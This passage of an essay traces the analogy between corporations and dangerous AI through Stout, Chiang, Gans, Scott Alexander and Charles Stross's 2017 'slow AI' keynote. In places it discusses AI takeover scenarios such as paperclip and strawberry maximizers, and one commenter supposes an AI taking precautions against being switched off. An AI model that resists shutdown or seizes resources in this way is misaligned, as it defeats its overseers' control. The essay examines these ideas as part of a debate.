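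The law professor Lynn Stout thought that this protection leaves no real duty to maximize shareholder value. In *The Shareholder Value Myth* (2012), she called pursuing it "a managerial choice, not a legal requirement". She thought directors could run a public company partly for its employees or for the public, as long as they didn't use their power to enrich themselves. Bainbridge disagrees, comparing the duty to the chewy centre of a Tootsie Pop lollipop, which is there even though a hard shell keeps people from reaching it. Courts usually decline to examine whether directors have maximized value, but the duty to try still exists. He quotes the Delaware judge Leo Strine, who wrote that the idea that directors may act for any reason they like "does not happen to be true".

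Bainbridge seems to be right about what the duty is, and Stout about what will happen to directors who give their workers a raise. Stout's point matters more for Doctorow's claim, because a prohibition that courts almost never apply doesn't control directors the way code controls a computer. Doctorow's reference to quarterly returns is wrong on either view. The Michigan court expressly allowed plans "for a long future", and Bainbridge writes that no serious jurist or scholar thinks directors must maximize short-term profits. The law lets directors benefit shareholders at other people's expense, but it doesn't forbid empathy. At most, directors have to be able to present their kindness as good for business, which Henry Ford declined to do in the Michigan case.

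All of this was already being discussed publicly when Doctorow wrote. In April 2015 The New York Times had run a debate called *What Are Corporations' Obligations to Shareholders?*, with Stout and Bainbridge on opposite sides. Kuipers had discussed the Ford and Craigslist cases in 2012, and concluded that it is "not illegal" for a company to weigh other people's interests if it can show that doing so serves long-term shareholder value. He suggested that a company with a lot of property in coastal cities could easily justify spending on climate change.

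### What remains if the duty is loose

The comparison can hold even if no law requires companies to maximize shareholder value, because they face other pressures to do so. Brookings' *What must corporate directors do?* (2016) says share prices barely rose in the 1970s, and investors responded over the next two decades by buying up companies. Directors and managers became much more likely to lose their jobs in a takeover, whatever the law allowed them to do. Stout adds that companies gave chief executives stock options to make them care about the share price, and that by the 1990s executives, journalists and business professors had embraced shareholder value with "near-religious fervor".

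About thirty American states have loosened the duty by passing "constituency statutes", which allow directors to consider employees, creditors and communities as well as shareholders. In *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargained*, Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita (2020) examined two decades of company sales under these laws and found that corporate leaders negotiated benefits for shareholders, executives and directors, but made little use of their power to protect anyone else. JD Supra's *The Horror The Horror* describes a similar complaint about Twitter, whose leaders had often proclaimed their commitment to other groups. Three scholars said the leaders disregarded those groups when they sold the company to Elon Musk, but didn't accuse them of breaking the law.

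This is good evidence that legal permission alone changes little, though the sale of a company is unusual because executives who are about to leave have less reason to keep their staff's goodwill. The benefits that leaders obtained for themselves also fit Krugman's view that insiders use the company better than they fit Doctorow's view that the company uses people.

Stout's main example raises a different problem for the comparison, because it involves a gamble that a competent maximizer of shareholder value wouldn't have taken. In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig killed eleven people. A national commission traced the blowout to decisions by BP's employees and contractors to skip standard safety procedures to cut costs. Each day of delay was costing about $1 million, while the disaster took nearly $100 billion off BP's stock market value.

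Stout argued that managers serve an imaginary shareholder who cares only about one company's share price today, while most real shareholders are people with pensions, other investments and consciences. In AI terms, managers have given the company a badly specified goal, and the company is misaligned even with its owners. This comparison is more interesting than Doctorow's because it doesn't require the company to be good at anything. It also leaves managers more responsible for their actions, since they can't say the law forced them.

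Strine, in *Our Continuing Struggle with the Idea That For-Profit Corporations Seek Profit* (2012), was puzzled that people are still dismayed when companies that pursue profit harm their employees or the environment. He thought people should have expected this behaviour, which is much the same as what Doctorow described.

### Calm from Lisi, a different worry from Travers

The physicist Garrett Lisi used the comparison partly to reassure people. In *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* (2015), on the website Edge, he agreed that corporations are "sociopaths" that act without love or care for human beings. But he thought they had also been a great force for good and mostly obey the law. He expected the first superintelligent machines to be expensive to run, so they would have to earn money. As boards handed more decisions to them, the machines would do this by selling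 people things they wanted. He thought life would be much as it is now, with cheaper goods and more leisure. Lisi was more afraid of superintelligent machines controlled by governments, which make their own laws and compete by means that include murder and warfare.

Lisi's optimism depends on machines continuing to need customers and obey laws. He partly admitted this when he wrote that they would be motivated to cater to humans "at least for a while". The AI in the article Maly answered also behaves well only for a while. Still, Lisi's essay shows that someone can accept nearly all of Doctorow's description of corporations and be fairly optimistic, if he thinks that living with corporations has gone well so far.

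By 2017 the reply was familiar enough for people to make fun of it. A post on the blog Slate Star Codex listed, among the "constant hot takes" on AI risk, the question of whether the real superintelligent AI was capitalism. Mike Travers quoted this in July 2017 in *AI and Capitalism*, on Omniorthogonal, and admitted that his most popular post, from 2013, had been "exactly that hot take". He felt rather deflated to learn that it was a cliché.

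Travers explained that he had instead meant that AI and capitalism were related, because both are forms of "systematized instrumental rationality", the organised pursuit of whatever means will reach a given end. People create both for human purposes, and both seem able to develop goals of their own. The two were also becoming more closely connected. Forty years earlier, academics had done most AI research, in a culture shaped by the military, but now very rich companies such as Google and Baidu were doing it. He concluded that people should worry about the "all too real money and power maximizers" that would drive the development of AI, rather than about hypothetical paperclip maximizers.

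Travers's argument is better than Doctorow's because it doesn't depend on guessing what people are really afraid of. He claimed that companies will build the powerful AI systems and that the companies' aims will shape them. But this doesn't show that people should worry about companies "instead" of AI. He conceded that capitalism with AI might be far more dangerous than earlier forms, and a company rushing to make money is one of the more likely places for someone to build a paperclip maximizer by mistake.

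## What did Ted Chiang argue in 2017, and how was he answered?

Five months after Travers called the comparison a cliché, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang used it in a new way. BuzzFeed News had asked a group of writers about the forces that shaped 2017, and it published Chiang's response, *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, on 18 December. Doctorow had guessed at what the general public was really afraid of, and Chiang asked the same question about the people who run technology companies.

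### Strawberry fields

Chiang started with Elon Musk, who had told a meeting of American governors that summer that AI was "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization". In a Vanity Fair interview, Musk had given the example of an AI that picks strawberries, a variant of Bostrom's paperclip maximizer. The AI keeps redesigning itself to pick more, and may decide that the best way to do this is to destroy civilization and cover the Earth in strawberry fields.

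Chiang thought that most people find this absurd, but that many technologists don't because they are used to technology companies, which behave in the same way. Every start-up, he wrote, would like to grow exponentially and destroy its competitors until it has a monopoly. He argued that superintelligence is such a vague idea that one could just as reasonably imagine a kindly genie, or a mathematician that spends all its time on theorems no human can follow, but Silicon Valley imagined "no-holds-barred capitalism".

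The essay's central idea is insight. Psychologists say a patient has insight if he recognises he is ill. Chiang used the word more broadly, for the ability to step back and ask whether what one is doing is a good idea, and he thought it would be the best test of human-level thought in a machine. The strawberry picker can solve problems that no human can, but it never asks whether anyone needs so many strawberries. Chiang found this odd until he realised that machines without insight are all around us and "we just call them corporations".

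He immediately qualified this, writing that corporations "don't operate autonomously" and that their managers can presumably question a plan as well as anyone else. He attributed companies' lack of insight to capitalism, which he said doesn't reward managers for questioning plans and erodes their ability to do so by making them replace their own judgment of what is good with whatever the market decides.

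Chiang never used the phrase "slow AI", although Doctorow soon credited him with the view. Slowness has no part in his argument; he worried about how fast start-ups grow.

Chiang also likened internet companies to dangerous AI because both lacked outside control. People who predict disaster from AI say that an off button wouldn't work. Internet companies, Chiang wrote, had faced almost no regulation since 1996, when John Perry Barlow published a manifesto declaring that governments had no jurisdiction over cyberspace. Chiang found it ironic that anyone hoped to make AIs "friendly" when society had never managed to teach corporations ethics. He suspected that friendly AI was more fun to think about than industry regulation.

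His examples of harm were Uber and Facebook. Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, so it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and then deducted the payments from their earnings. Uber presented this as disrupting the car-loan industry, and Chiang called it predatory lending. Facebook had changed its motto from "Move fast and break things" to "Move fast with stable infrastructure", but the infrastructure it wanted to protect was its own. Many smaller developers offered paid versions of their apps without advertising or data collection, but Facebook did not. Chiang took this as a sign that Facebook's goal was to show people ads rather than connect them with their friends.

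Chiang considered whether technology companies were talking up the dangers of AI to distract people from all this. He reasoned that if they were, Mark Zuckerberg should have been giving the loudest warnings, but Zuckerberg was "pretty complacent about AI". Chiang concluded that the fear was sincere but reflected only "the inability of technologists to conceive of moderation as a virtue". He thought Musk and Bill Gates expected a superintelligent AI to stop at nothing because they had behaved that way themselves, and that they had unknowingly created "a devil in their own image".

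This is the projection argument. "Projection" is the psychologist's term for attributing one's own traits to somebody else. Chiang didn't use the word, but it appeared in the headline of Boing Boing's *Ted Chiang* (2017) on the day his essay came out.

At the end of the essay Chiang called for the machines to "wake up", meaning that companies should recognise the consequences of their behaviour. People often rethink their priorities after a friend or therapist points something out, and he wanted companies to do the same. He was asking them to practise capitalism differently, not to give it up.

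### A claim about companies and a claim about AI

According to the blogger Paul Robert Lloyd, BuzzFeed originally titled the essay *The Real Danger To Civilization Isn't AI: It's Runaway Capitalism*. Under that title, the essay reads as a comparison of dangers that rules out AI. The later title mainly accuses Silicon Valley and leaves open whether the fear of AI has any basis.

Both titles fit the essay because Chiang argued that large technology companies are a danger now and that the fear of superintelligence is unfounded.

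The claim about companies depends only on whether Google, Facebook and Amazon have a great deal of power and use it in ways that hurt people, and whether their managers and the state are doing too little to stop them. All of that could be true even if nobody had ever thought of superintelligence.

Chiang's claim about AI is harder to establish. He had to show that the fear of AI comes from the habits of technology executives and that there is no good independent reason for it. His case would also be stronger if a truly intelligent machine could be expected to have insight, and so to stop before it used up the planet.

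Chiang said little about independent reasons. He mentioned AlphaGo Zero, a program that had become the world's best Go player within days by playing against itself. But he wrote that its methods weren't useful for physical tasks and that a robot that could walk into someone's kitchen and scramble eggs was still a long way off. This argument has the same weakness as Doctorow's list of AI's failures, because the people giving the warnings were worried about later machines.

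### An economist replies

The next day the economics blog Digitopoly published *Ted Chiang gets a ton of economics wrong*. The post's author was almost certainly Joshua Gans of the University of Toronto, one of the blog's five writers. The author admits to having been "rather obsessed" lately with the idea of an AI that destroys the world by accident, and Gans had introduced his own paper on that subject on the blog a month earlier.

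Gans accepted that Google, Facebook and Amazon have power but thought calling them "profoundly anticompetitive" was overblown. Chiang had written that they escape antitrust scrutiny because they don't raise prices and so don't meet the traditional criteria for monopolies. Gans replied that Google and Facebook surely meet those criteria in their main markets, as Amazon does in some of its markets. He thought they attract considerable scrutiny as a result, which makes them hold back. He also said it was "just plain wrong" that nobody can run a business online without Google, since Facebook and Amazon do it.

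He suggested that Facebook has no ad-free version because the company doesn't believe users would pay more than it earns by showing them ads. He took this to mean that the ads probably don't annoy people very much, and that Facebook had found a balance rather than acting like a machine that places ads for their own sake.

These objections are weaker than Gans's title suggests. Chiang had written that it was "almost impossible" to do without Google, and Gans left out the "almost". Facebook and Amazon are also odd examples of ordinary businesses getting by, since they are two of the three giants Chiang was complaining about. If the companies are monopolies by the traditional criteria, Chiang was wrong about the criteria but still right to worry about the companies' power. Gans said he was convinced that antitrust scrutiny restrains them, but he cited no case. His account of Facebook's pricing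 is better economics than Chiang's, but it deals only with how annoying the ads are, and Chiang had also asked for a version that collects no private information.

Gans made a better point about Chiang's logic. If fear of AI is absurd, and executives hold it only because they overestimate what companies can do, the natural next step is to show that corporate power is exaggerated too. Chiang instead spent the rest of the essay arguing that the companies really are out of control. If he was right, executives who reason from companies to AI are at least starting from something true. Gans asked, "Does he think AI is a problem or not?" and complained that readers never find out.

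In Digitopoly's *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?* (2017), Gans gave his own reason why a paperclip maximizer might leave people alone. It would need the means to take resources away from humans, and the best way to get them might be to build a second, more aggressive AI and keep control of its off switch. But the second AI might become smarter than the first and see it as a threat. If the paperclip AI gave itself the new powers instead, its own goal might change without its noticing. So it faces the same control problem that humans face with AI, and if it is superintelligent, it will understand this and decide not to take the risk.

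He wrote that the AI would have to be 100 percent certain of keeping control before it went ahead. That seems too strict. A machine built to maximize the expected number of paperclips should accept a small risk of ruin for a good chance at a whole planet's worth. The abstract of the paper itself, Gans's *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), makes the more careful claim that an AI "may refrain" under certain designs.

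Even so, this is the right kind of argument for settling whether AI is dangerous, because its merit doesn't depend on the moral character of people in Silicon Valley. The AI researcher Yorick Wilks also focused on the danger itself in *Will There Be Superintelligence and Would It Hate Us?* (2017), published ten days after Chiang's article. He accepted that AI might have bad social effects but saw no reason yet to expect them on the "end-of-civilization scale" that Bostrom predicted.

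### Stars and fusion plants

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied on 15 January 2018 in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He agreed with Chiang that companies resemble the AIs people fear, and described both as non-human optimizers. Evolution optimizes for reproduction, capitalism for money and politics for getting elected, and none of them optimizes for everything that humans value. He argued that Facebook in a sense knows that people enjoy spending time with their friends offline, because everyone who works there knows it, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. He expected that a superintelligence would likewise know what people value but have no incentive to act on it.

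He objected to using the likeness as evidence that one of the two things isn't real. He wrote that fusion power plants would resemble stars in many ways, but that nobody concludes from this that stars are the real fusion plants and that humans will never build one.

The example is a good one because stars and fusion plants work by the same mechanism, so the existence of stars is a reason to think fusion power is possible. In the same way, if companies show that a system made of intelligent parts can pursue a narrow goal and ignore the harm it does, that is some reason to think a machine could do it too. A commenter called eqdw had reasoned this way himself. He could not take AI risk seriously until he came across the idea that capitalism was the real unfriendly AI, which made an abstract risk familiar to him.

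Alexander's point about Facebook is also the best reply to what Chiang said about insight. Chiang wrote that a superintelligent AI "ought to realize" that covering the planet in strawberry fields is in nobody's interest. But the companies he describes are full of people who could realise such things, and he had explained why that makes no difference. One commenter, Evan Þ, pointed out that Chiang believed Musk and Gates would stop at nothing to reach their goals, and asked why he was so sure that an AI wouldn't be like them.

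Another commenter, Peter, used his sweet tooth to show why insight might not help. He knows that his taste for sugar evolved to suit people with much more active lives, but he still likes sugar just as much. If he turns down cake, he does so because he also wants to stay healthy. An AI that wanted only paperclips could work out that this was a stupid goal, but it would have no other desire to weigh against it. It might even realize that humans would switch it off if they reached the same conclusion, and take precautions.

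Insight changes people's behaviour because they want several things at once. A machine could also be built with several goals, but somebody would have to do it deliberately and get it right. The researchers Chiang teased for wanting "friendly" AI were trying to work out how to do that.

### Can a motive refute a forecast?

Alexander was especially wary of the projection argument because of his work with patients. He said he is very reluctant to decide that a patient is projecting unless he knows them well. He gave the example of a woman who says she thinks her husband hates their children. A clumsy therapist suggests that she unconsciously hates them herself, and then it turns out that the husband has been abusing them.

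He also thought that anyone can find resemblances of this kind anywhere. To show this, he proposed that Einstein came up with the idea of stars that swallow everything around them because superstar physicists swallow the money that should go to the arts.

A commenter called blacktrance thought this was unfair, since AIs and companies both use resources to pursue a goal. He offered, without endorsing it, a milder version of Chiang's argument, in which the fault is parochialism. Someone who knows only horses, and knows that taller ones tend to be faster, might expect people to travel at 100 miles an hour on horses the size of skyscrapers. Executives who have spent their lives among companies that never question their goals might make a similar mistake about AI.

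This is the most plausible form of the argument, but it gives a reason to check the executives' forecast, not to reject it. The executives may be projecting, but knowing about ruthless companies might also make them better judges of ruthless machines.

Yudkowsky had given a general answer to this sort of reasoning in 2016, when the science journalist John Horgan interviewed him for Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. Horgan called the singularity an escapist fantasy, and Yudkowsky replied that Horgan was "trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people". For example, an AI might improve itself and then be clever enough to find another improvement k times as large. If k stays at 0.5, a gain of 10 points leads to further gains of 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total never passes 20. If k stays at 1.5, the gains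 are 10, 15 and 22.5, and they keep growing. The value of k depends on which better algorithms exist, so Horgan could not have learned it from believers' motives, even if he was right about them.

Alexander also pointed out that the worry about AI didn't come from Silicon Valley. Bostrom was at Oxford, Yudkowsky was probably living in Chicago when he began writing about it, and the philosopher David Chalmers and Stephen Hawking endorsed it before the technology billionaires did. Bostrom's paperclip example predates Musk's strawberry example by fourteen years. One commenter went back further, to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that the first "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people ever needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

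Another commenter, fuguenocht, replied that it doesn't matter where the idea started. Capitalism didn't start in Silicon Valley either, fuguenocht argued, and if the fear spread there so easily, that suggests people there found it congenial. This point is fair but limited. Chiang may have explained why Musk found the idea convincing, but he can't have explained why Bostrom thought of it.

Even Chiang's explanation that the billionaires feared AI because they were projecting is doubtful. Zuckerberg, whose company Chiang criticised more than any other, wasn't afraid of AI. Chiang used this to show that the warnings weren't a trick, but it counts just as much against projection, because if ruthlessness in business produced the fear, Zuckerberg should have had it too.

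Gates and Musk aren't perfect examples of people who care only about winning. One of Alexander's readers noted that Gates was giving away much of his fortune, and that Musk had put his early money into rockets and electric cars when a hedge fund would have paid better and sooner. A reader on Boing Boing argued that Musk knew what was wrong with corporations, had kept SpaceX private partly for that reason, and was worried about what would happen when something much faster gained the same power. If so, Musk was consciously comparing corporations to AI himself.

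### Was Chiang writing about AI at all?

Several commenters on Alexander's post thought he had missed the point. komponisto wrote that Chiang was arguing about capitalism, in effect saying that it is dangerous for the reasons technology billionaires think AI is dangerous. That is an argument against AI being dangerous only if one assumes that capitalism is safe. danielsodash described Chiang's view of AI as neutral, or at worst complacent, and suggested worrying about both AI and capitalism. ChuckleberryFinn said that Chiang had only played down AI relative to capitalism, and quoted Gans's complaint that readers never find out what Chiang thinks of AI as proof that Chiang hadn't taken a position.

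Others replied by quoting Chiang's statement that the sincerity of the fears "doesn't mean they reflect a real threat". That much could be simple caution, but the rest of his sentence attributes the fears to the technologists' character and leaves no room for a real danger. A commenter called Mellow Irony pointed out that words such as "doomsayers" and "fearmongering" weaken Chiang's case. If worrying about unfriendly AI is silly, and capitalism is like unfriendly AI, readers may wonder whether worrying about capitalism is silly too.

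Jack V probably came closest to explaining what happened. He thought that Chiang was writing for people who already considered superintelligence too unlikely to worry about, and so took this for granted. Alexander said much the same in the comments, where he promised to answer any argument Chiang made about AI itself. In a later article for The New Yorker, Chiang argued directly against the idea of an intelligence explosion.

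Chiang's defenders correctly said that Alexander hadn't addressed the claim about companies, though he hadn't tried to. But they were wrong to say that Chiang had made no claim about AI, and Alexander had a much stronger argument on that claim.

Some readers thought the likeness should make people more worried about AI. Ilya Shpitser wrote that humans have little hope of aligning a future AI if they can't even align corporations, which are much stupider and slower. Harry Maurice Johnston answered that corporations already exist and will resist any attempt to change their goals, whereas the builders of an AI can choose its goals before switching it on. Shpitser replied that people have sometimes designed institutions from scratch too, as the founders of the United States did, and that it still wasn't clear how to get them right.

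### Waking the companies up

The comments also contain a better test of Chiang's claim about companies than Gans's list of errors. Conrad Honcho argued that a paperclip company could never behave like a paperclip maximizer, because the price falls as paperclips pile up, and the company stops making them when they are no longer profitable. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would have no such signal. Morgan replied that this only shows that the company is maximizing profits instead. He asked what would make it stop pursuing profits, and a commenter called The Nybbler answered "Other companies".

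That is the standard answer in economics, and it is a good one for a biscuit maker with a dozen rivals. It is much less reassuring about the companies Chiang had in mind. He complained that start-ups want to destroy their competitors and that a few had largely succeeded. Gans, who disagreed with him about nearly everything else, accepted that Google and Facebook were monopolies in their main markets. If competition is what limits a company's pursuit of profit, a company without serious competitors needs some other limit, and the obvious one is the law.

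Chiang ended by asking companies to wake up, which is strange because he had just explained that capitalism doesn't reward executives for insight. A commenter using the name "reasoned argumentation" concluded that if somebody convinced Facebook to stop behaving like Facebook, another company would take its place. On Digitopoly, a reader called Frederick made the same point about executives, writing that one who decides to become a philanthropist "will simply be replaced".

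A third reader, Kien, was more hopeful, because public criticism seemed to have had some effect on Uber and Facebook. But such criticism works as a penalty for bad behaviour, and a company can respond to it without any insight, just as it would to a fine.

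## Who first called corporations "slow AIs", and what was meant?

Charles Stross gave his keynote at the Chaos Communication Congress, a yearly hacker conference, in Leipzig that December, nine days after BuzzFeed published Chiang's essay. In what is evidently his own comment under the published text of the speech, Stross says he came across the essay halfway through writing the speech and had been writing about the subject since 2010. The speech gave the phrase its best-known wording, but someone else had used nearly the same words on the day Chiang's essay came out.

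### From the singularity to the company register

Stross began with a problem from his work as a novelist. A writer imagining the world ten years ahead used to be able to assume that 90 percent of it already existed, 9 percent would follow from known trends, and 1 percent would be a complete surprise. By 2017 he put the surprises at 5 percent, and he wanted to know why.

Because he had written *Accelerando*, he expected some listeners to think he would blame an approaching singularity, but he rejected that explanation. He called transhumanism "a warmed-over Christian heresy" and traced it through the rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky to the Russian Orthodox thinker Nikolai Fyodorov. He saw little evidence that anyone would soon build a human-like, self-directed AI, or that many people wanted one. He thought engineers were building tools that optimize themselves in ways nobody understands,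 and that are no more like human intelligence than a Boeing 737 is like a seagull.

The religious origins aren't evidence either way, for the reason Yudkowsky gave Horgan. A 737 flies faster than a seagull and carries more, so a machine can outdo a living thing that it barely resembles.

Stross looked to history for a better explanation, and said that people had developed artificial intelligence "no earlier than 1553 and no later than 1844", by which he meant corporations. He didn't explain the first date, but he was probably thinking of the Company of Merchant Adventurers to New Lands, an early English company with shareholders, which sent ships to look for a north-east passage to China. The second is the year of Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act. Before it, founders generally needed a royal charter or their own Act of Parliament. The 1844 Act let anyone register a company for a fee, without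 the state having to approve each one, and a registered company was a legal person separate from its founders. Later laws limited what shareholders could lose if a company failed.

Stross took his definition of a corporation from Wikipedia, which quotes Stewart Kyd, who wrote the first English treatise on corporate law in 1793–94. Kyd called a corporation "a collection of many individuals united into one body", existing "under an artificial form", with perpetual succession and much the same legal powers that the Delaware statute grants.

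Kyd's definition supports the word "artificial" but doesn't mention intelligence or goals. It also describes a corporation's powers as dependent on its design and on what the law grants it, which makes corporations sound easier to control than they do in Stross's later description. Stross added the goals himself, simply stating that corporations have them and pursue them. Kuipers had treated this point more carefully in 2012.

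### Beer, batteries and cars

Stross's main argument is that any company, whether it sells beer or insurance, has to bring in money to survive. He called this instrumental convergence. Bostrom's agents seek resources because they work out that resources will be useful, whereas Stross's companies don't have to work anything out, because those that fail to seek money disappear. This makes Stross's version more plausible for a muddled organisation.

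Stross said that making money is as vital to companies as breathing is to mammals, but he went too far in also giving them an "implicit paperclip-maximizer goal", which would mean they pursue ever more money. Mammals need air, but they don't try to breathe as much as possible. The pressure on companies to keep making more money has to come from something other than this basic need, such as shareholders or takeover bids. A company can even go without profit for as long as investors keep funding it, as Uber had done for years.

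Stross thought Elon Musk was afraid of paperclip maximizers but hadn't noticed that he ran three of them. He called Tesla a battery maximizer, SpaceX a maximizer of payloads in orbit and SolarCity a maximizer of solar panels. He said all three were built to maximize shareholder returns, even if they "cook the planet" in the process. These are odd examples, since people buy batteries and solar panels partly to limit climate change. They also give each company two goals that can conflict. If batteries became unprofitable, Tesla would have to either stop making them or give up maximizing returns.

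Two days later, Doctorow credited Stross on Boing Boing with the same projection argument as Chiang. Stross's claim in the speech was weaker. He called Musk's alarm about AI "curiously mirror-blind", meaning Musk didn't see the resemblance, but Stross didn't say the resemblance had caused the alarm.

Stross's longest example was the car industry. Mass car ownership requires filling stations, pipelines and oil, and he connected the oil with the occupation of Iraq and a client dictatorship in Saudi Arabia. It also brings laws against jaywalking, and suburbs so spread out that buses and trams work badly in them. Companies pay lobbyists, and sometimes bribes, to get the laws they need. Stross cited Ernest Marples, Britain's transport minister in the 1960s, when many branch railway lines closed and road-building surged. Marples made a fortune in those years from shares in a motorway construction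 company.

Stross admitted that the car industry by itself "isn't a pure paperclip maximizer". But he thought that cars, oil, road-building and insurance together formed a paperclip-maximizing ecosystem, which kills about 1.25 million people a year as a side effect of selling cars. He said this figure, the World Health Organization's count of road deaths worldwide, rivals the First World War. Road deaths continue every year, but the war's annual toll was nearly twice as high, with roughly nine million soldiers killed in a little over four years.

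The count measures the harm done by driving, only part of which comes from the pursuit of profit. People would still die on the roads if the government made all the cars. To blame the companies, Stross needed an estimate of how many deaths would have been avoided if the industry had lobbied less. He was also no longer talking about corporations by this point, because cars, oil, roads and insurance don't share a board or a set of accounts. Marples, the only individual in the story, fits Krugman's description of people who enrich themselves better than a story about machines.

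### Two ways that regulation fails

Stross also used cars as evidence that people can make such systems safer. He said that brakes on all four wheels were optional in the 1930s, seat belts weren't standard in the 1950s, and cars still had no crumple zones in the 1970s. He credited the improvement to legally required standards, and called regulatory agencies the usual tool for keeping paperclip maximizers from running amok.

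One way they fail is regulatory capture, when an industry gains control of its regulator. An agency needs staff who understand the technology, and most people who do are industry insiders. Once in office, they may help their former colleagues by removing protections for the public or by raising barriers against new competitors. Stross's example was Ajit Pai, a former lawyer for the telecoms company Verizon who now headed the US Federal Communications Commission. Pai had just voted to abolish the net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic.

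The other failure is regulatory lag, when a technology changes so fast that a rule is out of date by the time it takes effect. In 2011 the European Union began to require websites to warn visitors about cookies, the small files that sites use to track them. Stross thought this would have been a good idea in 1993 or 1996, but by 2011 companies had other ways to track people. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, said in 1995 that the web went through five years of change every year. At that rate, a delay of 15 to 18 years amounts to 75 to 90 years of change, which is why Stross called the rule nearly a century late.

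He also mentioned that the European Court of Justice had ruled that month that Uber was a taxi service and not just an app. By then Uber was eight years old and had spread around the world, subsidizing its drivers to put rival firms out of business. He pointed out that a taxi driver can get very hungry in eight years. The example suggests that "slow" is relative, because Uber was an organisation of people, with meetings and lawyers, and still moved much faster than the courts. Stross expected the law to do even worse against AI software.

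### Several goals and a captured democracy

Stross then qualified his comparison by saying that real companies, unlike the imaginary paperclip machine, have several agendas. Besides their stated goal, they seek profit, expand into new areas and try to please whoever is in charge. People who repeat the comparison often leave this out. Mishra, for example, summarises the analogy as the claim that corporations pursue "a single objective (profit)".

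This qualification matters a great deal because a paperclip maximizer is frightening for having no reason to hold back. People can appeal to a company's other goals, such as keeping up its product or satisfying its chief executive. The chief executive's influence also means that individuals matter. Stross said that companies can to some extent be trained to serve their chief executives, but that they can get rid of one who does them damage. He cited the film producer Harvey Weinstein, whose company had fired him in October 2017 after many women accused him of sexual harassment and assault. Firing him did not save the company, which went bankrupt five months later.

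In the next part of the speech, Stross returned to the argument of "Invaders from Mars", with AIs in place of the aliens. He blamed the political upheavals of the time on "the capture of post-1917 democratic institutions by large-scale AIs". He argued that corporations had distorted governments over several decades and that the main parties had leaders who suited the resulting system. In his account, voters who felt ignored then supported Brexit and Donald Trump, and racism also played some part in Trump's support. He gave no evidence that these voters objected to corporate power. Trump was a businessman who promised to cut regulation, so voting for him is hard to see as a rebellion against companies.

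### From old firms to new software

Stross wanted to use the history to make a forecast. He asked what people could learn from the old, slow AIs about the new ones, meaning deep learning and systems that use huge amounts of data.

Stross's answer began in 1995, when businesses started paying for the public web with advertising. He called this a terrible design decision, though he noted that Doctorow put more weight on financial deregulation. Advertisers need people's attention, but a week has only 168 hours, and an advert for dog biscuits is wasted on a cat owner like him. To earn more from the same hours, companies have to find out who people are and keep them looking. People look at horrors as readily as at pleasant things, which is why traffic slows beside an accident, so software that shows people whatever holds their attention will show them horrors.

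This is the most convincing part of the speech, because it explains how a company's goal gets into its software. The company needs revenue, which depends on attention, so its engineers build software to maximize attention. The complaint against Meta that Laster later considered alleges much the same thing. But the argument doesn't require the company to be an AI, since an ordinary business that depended on advertising would build the same software for the same reason.

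Stross described four things this might lead to. The first was propaganda aimed at individual voters, with the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica as his example. The first commenter on the text asked whether the firm was really "a ramshackle scam" that the campaigns had largely ignored. The second was fake video. Stross predicted that by 2027 nobody would be able to believe a video unless a cryptographic signature linked it to the device that recorded it, and this forecast has held up well.

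The third was addictive apps. A start-up called Dopamine Labs already sold tools that could make any app more addictive, and Apple's new iPhone X could detect where its owner was looking. Stross imagined an app that combined the two and kept adjusting its images to suit each person's reactions.

Stross ended with a hypothetical phone game that organises mobs. It uses people's data to identify and locate members of a hated group. After getting players used to working in teams, it starts rewarding them for violence. Stross said that the developer wouldn't be an extremist, "just a paperclip maximizer doing what it does". One commenter asked what corporation would want its users to attack people, and another suggested arms manufacturers and prison owners. Stross had already weakened the comparison by saying that the game would target whoever the developer hated, since Bostrom's paperclip maximizer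 doesn't hate anyone.

### Does the word "AI" help?

Stross called the speech polemical and said he had no solution to offer. After listing some of the history he was leaving out, including the germ theory of disease and the rise of feminism, he said he was framing the talk in terms of AI because this was a "technocentric congress".

In January 2018, MetaFilter users discussing the speech argued over whether this framing was a good idea. A user called chortly, who shared Stross's left-wing politics, thought Stross had made a milder version of the mistake he criticised in believers in the singularity. Chortly thought they surround AI with mystery and Stross had done the same to corporations, which people already know how to regulate. Chortly pointed out that people have for centuries imagined groups of humans as one giant, frightening being, as on the cover of Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*.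 Chortly also argued that the powerful mostly get their way by old methods such as bribery and cheating, and that calling companies AIs makes them harder to regulate by making the task look hopeless.

XMLicious replied that AI wasn't mysterious to a hall full of hackers, many of whom had probably built simple AI programs. Such people can say software "wants" something the way they would say a plant wants sunlight. XMLicious added that Stross was calling for regulation, which would make little sense if he thought AIs were unstoppable.

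XMLicious was probably right about the people in the hall, but the phrase soon reached many others. Capture and lag, the most practical ideas in the speech, are familiar from the study of regulation and don't depend on the comparison, though it gave programmers a reason to listen to a talk about company law.

### Who used the words first?

Stross used several versions of the phrase in Leipzig, including plain "slow AIs" for Musk's companies. The earliest known use for corporations is nine days older and comes from *Corporations are robots, my friend* (2017), a MetaFilter thread about Chiang's essay. On 18 December, a user called egypturnash asked how to destroy "these malignant, slow AIs we call 'corporations'", or make them work for people. Egypturnash daydreamed about laws that would force every corporation in a city or state to consider the consequences of its actions, and expected companies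 to fight them "tooth and nail".

Egypturnash didn't invent the idea, though, and had help with the wording. Less than two hours earlier, a user called infinitewindow had written in the same thread that Stross had said "on more than one occasion" that malevolent AIs had existed for centuries as "slower, paper-based lifeforms" known as limited corporations. Chiang's essay, the subject of the thread, contains the line "we just call them corporations", and *The UFAI among us* had included the sentence "We call them corporations" years before. Combining infinitewindow's "slower" with Chiang's line gives something very close to egypturnash's sentence, and to the one Stross spoke nine days later.

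Stross was a member of MetaFilter and was probably still writing his speech that week, so he may have seen the comment, but there is no evidence that he did. If infinitewindow remembered correctly, Stross had already been describing companies as slow artificial beings and didn't need the comment to get the idea. Most likely, he and egypturnash each shortened Stross's earlier description.

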